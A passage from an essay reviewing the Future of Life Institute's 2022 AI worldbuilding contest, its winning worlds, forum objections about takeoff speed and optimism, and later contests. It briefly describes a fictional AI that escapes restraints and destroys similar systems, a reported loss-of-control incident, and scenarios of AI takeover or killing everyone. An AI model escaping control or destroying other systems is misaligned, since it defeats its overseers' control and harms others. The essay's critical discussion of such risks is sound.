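All the other AI is narrow, but Vassar uses the word broadly enough to include successors to the GPT models that are good at most intellectual tasks. Most people in the story can't tell these models from AGI. The models could replace every office worker, yet the workers stay, spend their days on office politics and recover with AI therapists, which are good enough to cut fatal overdoses to perhaps a third of the real-world rate.

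Starting in childhood, people drift into separate media bubbles, depending largely on which products reach them first. The largest bubble is Chinese and roughly Confucian, where machines constantly watch people and help them thank their parents properly. Hundreds of millions of others live in pornographic universes under what Vassar calls mind control. In the United States, only Microsoft, Amazon, Tesla and Walmart can still organise anything large. The dollar has collapsed. Cryptocurrency hides wealth so well that kidnapping gangs keep some of the best records of who is rich, and start-ups buy those records to find investors.

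The contest required a world that was not a dystopia and had good prospects. Vassar argued that his world qualifies because daily life is calm and comfortable. Energy is almost free, travel is cheap, children learn four or five times faster, and life expectancy in China is well over 100. He said that our world would frighten people from his 2045 much more than theirs would frighten us. He also called the story fairly close to a best case, and put the chance that such a system would collapse well before 2045 at more than 70%.

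The first half of this defence works if comfort counts for more than truth or freedom. The second half is harder to reconcile with the rule, because Vassar says that quarantine can't last and that somebody must eventually find a permanent solution. He seems to have thought the main problem was the contest's timetable. He argued that making AGI safe would take thousands of years' worth of philosophical progress, which nobody could make in 20 years. He expected humanity to survive because real AGI would arrive more slowly than the rules allowed. The balance of power is also doubtful, since the Chinese state thrives while the American one has few means left to govern.

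### "Computing Counsel"

Mark L, Patrick B and Natalia C belong to a small art club and entered the contest for practice. Mark explains their world in the Future of Life Institute's *What if AI advisors helped us make better decisions?* episode. The changes in their world begin with better ad blockers. When someone wants trousers, an AI filter collects anonymous reports from other people's filters on how satisfied their owners were, and estimates which pair this buyer would like. Advertisers fight back, but no human sees their ads any more, and the ad-funded internet ends. AI then gathers information on request and presents it differently to each person, so there are no web pages in the old sense.

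Something like this had begun by 2025, when Google often put an AI-written summary above its search results. The Pew Research Center found that people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. Websites lose readers in this way, much as Mark expected. But Google, which produces the summaries, is the largest seller of online advertising, whereas Mark's filters serve only the user's interests.

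Personalised art causes a different problem, called art paralysis syndrome. Mark pictured something like a Netflix series that suits one viewer so well that they cannot stop watching. Doctors can treat the syndrome by chemically resetting a person's desires. Neo-ascetics, a movement that rejects indulgence in such media, use the same treatment to remove their own sex drives. Members of the art club told Mark that nobody would choose this, and he replied that lonely people might.

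The filters grow into advisers, and by 2045 most people regard them as persons and friends. Social circles shrink to between 20 and 100 people. The advisers can cause harm unintentionally. Mark gave the example of someone who eats garlic at lunch. Everyone else's adviser estimates a 1% chance that meeting this person will be unpleasant and suggests seeing somebody else, so the garlic eater spends the afternoon alone without knowing why. Riesen called this an insidious form of discrimination, and Mark agreed.

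Even the basic income comes about because companies are selfish. A company that makes up 20% of the economy might pay 20% of the cost but expect people to spend 40% of the money on its products. For every $100 paid out, it would contribute $20 and take in $40, so it lobbies for the scheme. Several companies expect this kind of gain, and they can't all be right. Mark says most of them are wrong, because the advisers send customers to small producers who make better things.

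The early developers in this world try to control AI with a "death drive", an urge to destroy itself that takes over if the system escapes its restraints. One system misjudges the boundary between itself and others like it, and destroys them. People later regard the method as a moral disaster, and Mark said repeatedly that nobody should try it. The later advisers are each made up of competing parts, which Mark called a parliament, and the advisers also watch one another. He admitted he didn't know how to stop one part from taking over.

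### How the five compare

Vassar and Mark treat alignment as a hard problem. Vassar's characters can only contain the problem, while Mark's try a bad solution and then a better one that might still fail. Whitaker and Bornfree give their AIs a convenient trait, anxiety in one case and a love of bodily sensation in the other, which comes close to assuming the problem is solved. "Crossing Points" focuses more on whether AI works for the people it serves, since even a perfectly obedient AGI could fail to understand the grandfather.

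The economics are also underdeveloped. Three of the worlds depend on a basic income, but none of them has a convincing account of who pays for it. Czech said her team had no economist and needed one.

The five worlds still contain a lot of conflict, which makes them easier to believe. The HUMEN still distrust the systems that everybody else depends on, and the neo-ascetics still refuse most of what AI produces. In "Digital Nations" the gap between rich and poor has only begun to close, and in "Hall of Mirrors" people no longer agree on enough facts to debate their differences.

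## Objections to the contest, the replies, and what came of it

People objected to FLI's ground rules as soon as it announced them in January 2022, mostly in the Effective Altruism Forum comments on its post *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*. Several readers thought nobody could write an honest entry that satisfied all seven rules, and one of the organisers replied to them.

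### Five years of AGI without an upset

Much of the dispute concerned rules 2 and 4, which together require AGI to exist for at least five years while the US, the EU and China keep their balance of power. One commenter expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI, and with it a technological singularity, progress so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. If so, no story that follows the rules is plausible. Another reader worried that the entries would teach people false assumptions about AI.

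The organiser replied that FLI wanted a scenario that was interesting but "not too interesting". FLI had tried to vary one thing at a time and did not claim that the result was the most likely future. The organiser also denied that a fast takeoff was certain, citing forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, who gave about a 20% chance that takeoff would last more than 60 months. But 60 months is the five years in the rules, so even by the organiser's own figure the contest's world was a minority scenario, though far from impossible.

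A commenter named Rohin suggested a way through. AGI is a vague term, so an entrant could apply it to the AI of about seven years before the singularity and set the story two years before. Czynski, one of the contest's harshest critics, objected that even a slow takeoff would disrupt geopolitics and that the rules described "no takeoff at all". The reply to Czynski used a common definition of slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over eight years before it first doubles over two. The calculation runs like this:

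1. Doubling in eight years means growing by about 9% a year, because 1.09 to the eighth power is about 2. That was roughly twice the growth rate at the time.
2. Suppose growth reaches 9% halfway through those eight years, and call the AI of that moment AGI. Four years of the first doubling remain.
3. The next doubling takes two years, at about 41% a year.
4. Only after that does output start to double in six months, and the singularity comes later still.

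Four years plus two makes six, so more than six years separate AGI from the singularity, and the contest needed only five.

Czynski answered that a first doubling as slow as eight years was implausible once AI could improve itself, and that even this scenario would cause massive disruption. The arithmetic supports the second point: if AGI arrives in 2040 and everything then follows the calculation's minimum times, the two-year doubling begins in 2044. The entrant's hopeful 2045 would fall in the middle of that doubling, with the world economy growing by about 41% a year. A singularity can therefore be five years away when AGI arrives, but three great powers would stay in balance only if they shared the growth fairly evenly, and nothing in the calculation suggests they would.

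### Playing on "easy mode"

Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts of AI development, did not object to asking for a good future, but he was concerned about how entrants would get there. Whether AI turns out well depends partly on facts that people can't change, such as how fast takeoff is, how hard alignment is, and whether smaller accidents give warning of larger ones. Entrants would naturally assume the convenient answer to each. Anyone who then tried to carry out their plans would fail, because the real world would not match those assumptions.

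He compared this to asking people in January 2020 for optimistic stories about Covid-19. Writers would make the virus less infectious and less deadly than it was, masks and vaccines more effective, and people more compliant with lockdowns. A government that planned from these stories might order lockdowns harsh enough to damage the economy and people's mental health but too mild to control the virus, because mild lockdowns had worked in the stories.

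Kokotajlo suggested telling entrants to begin with a realistic future and then describe actions that would steer it toward a good outcome. The actions could be difficult, since people can still aim at them, but lucky assumptions would count as cheating. He also suggested that judges mark down any entry written on "easy mode". He thought it even more important to warn the people who might act on the winning ideas.

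The organiser agreed that the interesting part of a hopeful story is what people achieve by their own choices, and said FLI would think about adjusting the rules. In the note it added to the launch post on 21 January, FLI didn't ask for realism about takeoff or alignment.

Some of the winning worlds rely on convenient facts, as Kokotajlo predicted. In "Digital Nations", the digital persons are held back by anxiety, a convenient fact about minds that no government could arrange. In "To Light", Yass chose a takeoff speed that made a good outcome harder to reach, but he still needed researchers to be able to read an AI's stored knowledge in time.

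### Whether a familiar future is a misleading one

Other criticism concerned the contest's purpose and drew on *Eutopia is Scary*, an essay in which the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a truly good future would be strange enough to frighten people today. One commenter argued that the ground rules forced every entry to look normal, which made the entries more misleading than dystopias or utopias. The rules seemed to assume Robin Hanson's view of AI, in which progress is gradual and many developers have AGIs of similar strength. The commenter advised entrants to break four of the seven rules, and said that if FLI promoted such futures, it would at best be lying to the public and at worst be fooling itself.

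The contest's most thorough defender in the thread, almost certainly Jackson Wagner, pointed out that FLI had asked about 2045, which need not be humanity's final state. He added that if people solved alignment, they would probably ask their AGI to change the world slowly enough for them to enjoy it. He joked that he had written enough comments to have entered the contest by now, and Wagner later returned to the thread as a finalist.

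He also thought it must be possible to describe even a very strange good future honestly. The alternatives were to hide it from the public, to invent a pleasant substitute, or to describe it so frighteningly that people rejected something they would have liked. The stars in the sky convey infinity better than the apples in a bucket, although both comparisons fall short.

Czynski replied that the contest did invent a pleasant substitute, and that nothing guarantees that a future which is good for its inhabitants, who may no longer be human in the present sense, will sound appealing in today's language. Kokotajlo agreed about the propaganda and said he would support the contest enthusiastically without its unrealistic constraints. He also offered a reading of the rules that he could accept, in which an aligned AGI might hold all the real power and release technology gradually to spare people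 the shock. It might also leave many decisions to the US, the EU and China because people still wanted those governments to matter.

Wagner welcomed this as the kind of work FLI was looking for. He thought a writer could fairly describe an outcome with a 30% chance, but that a story about one with a 0.001% chance might mislead readers unless it showed the most realistic route to its goal. He conceded that the contest would tempt people to write that alignment "turned out to be surprisingly easy". His greater concern was that the most realistic path to a good 2045 might be one FLI would never publish, such as a secret group of AI developers running the world. The organiser agreed with most of what he wrote, and described the contest as the first step in a larger programme that would include other sets of constraints.

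A story can serve as a goal in this way only if readers know roughly how unlikely it is. FLI didn't ask entrants for probabilities, though Vassar volunteered one for "Hall of Mirrors" on the podcast.

### What the entrants thought afterwards

After becoming a finalist, Wagner returned to the thread and applied Kokotajlo's test to his own entry. He wrote that it played on easy mode by making the spread of prediction markets and other new institutions look effortless and inevitable. He thought better governance was achievable in reality, but a long shot that would happen only if many people worked hard for it. He hoped his story would inspire some of that work, and felt this partly excused its lack of realism.

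He was also surprised by how gloomy many of the finalists were. They worried about giant corporations and the climate but mostly not about alignment, which many entrants didn't seem to realise was a hard problem. So the critics were right to expect too much optimism about alignment, though the stories were less cheerful overall than some of them may have expected.

Yass entered the contest because of the objections. He told Riesen in the Future of Life Institute interview that people who called the rules impossible "had a really good point, but there were holes in it", and he enjoyed looking for a way to meet the rules. He thinks people who never work out in detail how an ambitious change might happen end up with a narrow idea of what is possible. He would like more stories about why governments fail to cooperate, since he doesn't trust diplomats to explain it candidly.

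The Cambridge team study catastrophic risks, and some of them had never tried to write about a good future. Lara Mani said in the episode on "Core Central" that they held back for much of the process before relaxing into it. She found optimism refreshing and thought it suggested new ways to talk about risk. One of the three team members on the episode said that people associate optimism with a certain kind of Silicon Valley libertarianism, and wanted to see a wider range of hopeful futures.

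All these people had won prizes, and most of them were speaking on FLI's own podcast. The 124 teams that didn't reach the final might have been less enthusiastic.

### FLI's four goals

FLI had given four reasons for running the contest: to get people to think more positively about the future, to gather ideas for its own policy work and projects, to find collaborators outside its usual circle, and to improve the way it talked about risk. A reader of the launch post asked FLI to publish a retrospective that summer. The contest page on FLI's website gives the number of entries and repeats what FLI hoped for, but does not assess the results.

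The clearest effort towards the first goal was the Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest, a television-writing competition. Hollywood, Health & Society, a University of Southern California programme that advises screenwriters, ran it in partnership with FLI and others. Jones called it "very much a follow-up initiative" to the worldbuilding contest. Writers had to submit a pilot for a series set in a future they would like to live in, between 2045 and 2100 according to the call for scripts.

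Hollywood, Health & Society (2023) announced that the programme had received nearly 100 scripts and given five finalists $7,500 each. In April 2023 it awarded the $20,000 grand prize to Oriana Schwindt for *Merryville*, a murder mystery set in a small Pennsylvania town that has been a model of peace and sustainability for 50 years. Schwindt described herself as "an inveterate doomer and writer of dystopia" who wanted to imagine a better world for once. She is a very good example of the change FLI wanted, but she is only one writer, and a script reaches few people unless somebody films it.

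FLI also gave Hollywood, Health & Society $170,000, according to FLI's grant page, *University of Southern California* (2023). The grant was for education about nuclear weapons and irresponsible uses of AI, and for encouraging positive futures.

The podcast was the other main attempt to reach the public. Stored copies of pages on its hosting site, Zencastr, show 78 plays for the winning world's episode and 33 for the "Core Central" episode. Those counts leave out Spotify, Apple Podcasts and YouTube, so the real audience was probably larger. Forum readers also showed limited interest. Wagner's post about the series earned 9 points from voters on LessWrong and 18 on the Effective Altruism Forum, where his earlier guide to the finalists had earned 44. These figures don't measure whether listeners became more hopeful.

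There is no evidence that any policy began with a contest entry. On its contest page, FLI hopes that the worlds "will inspire real-world initiatives" but gives no example. As a precedent, the launch post mentioned several FLI policy initiatives that had come out of the Augmented Intelligence Summit in 2019. The idea Aguirre liked to cite, AI assistants with a legal duty to their users, also came from that summit, so it can't count as a result of the contest.

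The summit may have suited the purpose better. FLI's staff spent it developing ideas face to face with the other participants, whereas in 2022 they received finished documents from strangers. Mani described a similar problem with the role-playing exercises that governments and researchers held before Covid-19. The exercises produced many recommendations for dealing with a pandemic, but these often never became policy.

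The contest did bring people together. Mani worked with AI researchers in her own building she otherwise rarely dealt with. But several of the winners already belonged to the circles FLI wanted to look beyond. Some of the Cambridge team came from a centre for studying existential risk, Vassar had run an AI-risk organisation, and Wagner was active on the Effective Altruism Forum. The teams from Nairobi and Bristol were closer to what FLI wanted, but neither is known to have worked with it since the podcast.

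The best-documented collaboration involved the organisers. Aguirre and Yelizarova discussed the contest on the Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope Podcast*. Foresight, a non-profit that promotes frontier science, also held its own 2045 worldbuilding challenge. "Cities of Orare" won first place with a world where AI-powered prediction markets spread across Africa and then the world, according to the Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope Worldbuilding* episode. The idea is close to Wagner's, but the episode's description doesn't connect the two. Foresight later made a free online course with FLI, with Aguirre among the guest lecturers. The hosts introduced the course in the Foresight Institute's *Worldbuilding for a Hopeful AI Future*.

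FLI believed that a vivid picture of disaster can make people oppose a technology altogether, because they react to the possibility of disaster and ignore its probability. Communicators therefore like to pair warnings with hope, but FLI said it lacked good descriptions of what to hope for. The contest supplied some, yet FLI's later campaigns have relied mostly on warnings.

### Later contests and FLI's turn against superintelligence

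In 2022 Wagner suggested that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) balance things out with a contest about how everything could go horribly wrong. Two years later FLI held a similar contest, *Superintelligence Imagined*, for creative work that explained superintelligence and its risks. It offered a $20,000 grand prize and five prizes of $10,000, and drew more than 180 submissions. Its brief described AI that might improve itself until it set off an intelligence explosion, a possibility that FLI had kept in the background in its 2022 rules.

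Another contest offered more than $100,000 for videos, games and other digital media based on Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human*. Graphic Competitions' *Keep The Future Human Creative Contest* says entrants had to address how people can keep control, purpose and meaning in a future shaped by AI. These contests used other assumptions, as the organiser had promised, but they weren't the series of alternative hopeful worlds the promise seemed to suggest.

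Foresight kept the hopeful format in its $10,000 challenge for 2026, which appears in Existential Hope's *AI Futures Worldbuilding Course* and asked for a future where AI has gone right. The gallery of worlds from the course is set in 2035, which gave entrants nine years to fill, compared with 23 for entrants in 2022.

AI's progress has made a shorter horizon reasonable. According to the Keep The Future Human website, AI has learned to write computer code, discover medical treatments and win mathematics contests. By the summer of 2026, FLI's newsletters were reporting a loss-of-control incident at OpenAI and a request from more than 1,000 AI company employees for an option to slow down.

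This makes rule 2 easier to believe and rule 4 harder. AGI by 2040 no longer seems an especially bold assumption. But the slow-takeoff calculation, using its minimum figures, puts the singularity only a little more than six years after AGI, so it fits the contest only if AGI arrives in about 2039 or 2040. If AGI came in 2030, an entrant would need a much slower takeoff or a deliberate halt to explain 15 years of stability.

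Kokotajlo went on to write scenarios the way he had recommended. In April 2025 he and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, which begins with their best guesses about the pace of AI and has superintelligence arriving within a year of AI that can take over most programming. In one of its two endings, the United States and China race ahead and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, the leading American developer slows down and people survive. Both endings share the same background facts but differ in what people decide. As a scenario, *AI 2027* can't settle how long the gap between AGI and superintelligence would be.

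FLI now campaigns against superintelligence. Its website features the *Statement on Superintelligence*, in which AI researchers, faith leaders, policymakers and others oppose unsafe superintelligence. It also features *Control Inversion*, a study in which Aguirre argues that superintelligent agents would absorb power rather than give it to their builders. If he is right, the US, the EU and China couldn't preserve their balance of power by each owning a superintelligence, because none of them would control it. The critics made a similar point in 2022 about power after AGI.

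This doesn't mean FLI has disowned its rules. The rules required AGI, which is less advanced than superintelligence, and FLI had always called them assumptions. A world could satisfy all seven if governments stopped at roughly human-level AI, and "Peace Through Prophecy" comes close to this with its international controls on chips and research. Such a halt would also pass Kokotajlo's test because, although it would be very hard to achieve, people would have brought it about themselves. An entrant who simply writes that superintelligence took decades to arrive has assumed the good luck Kokotajlo warned about.
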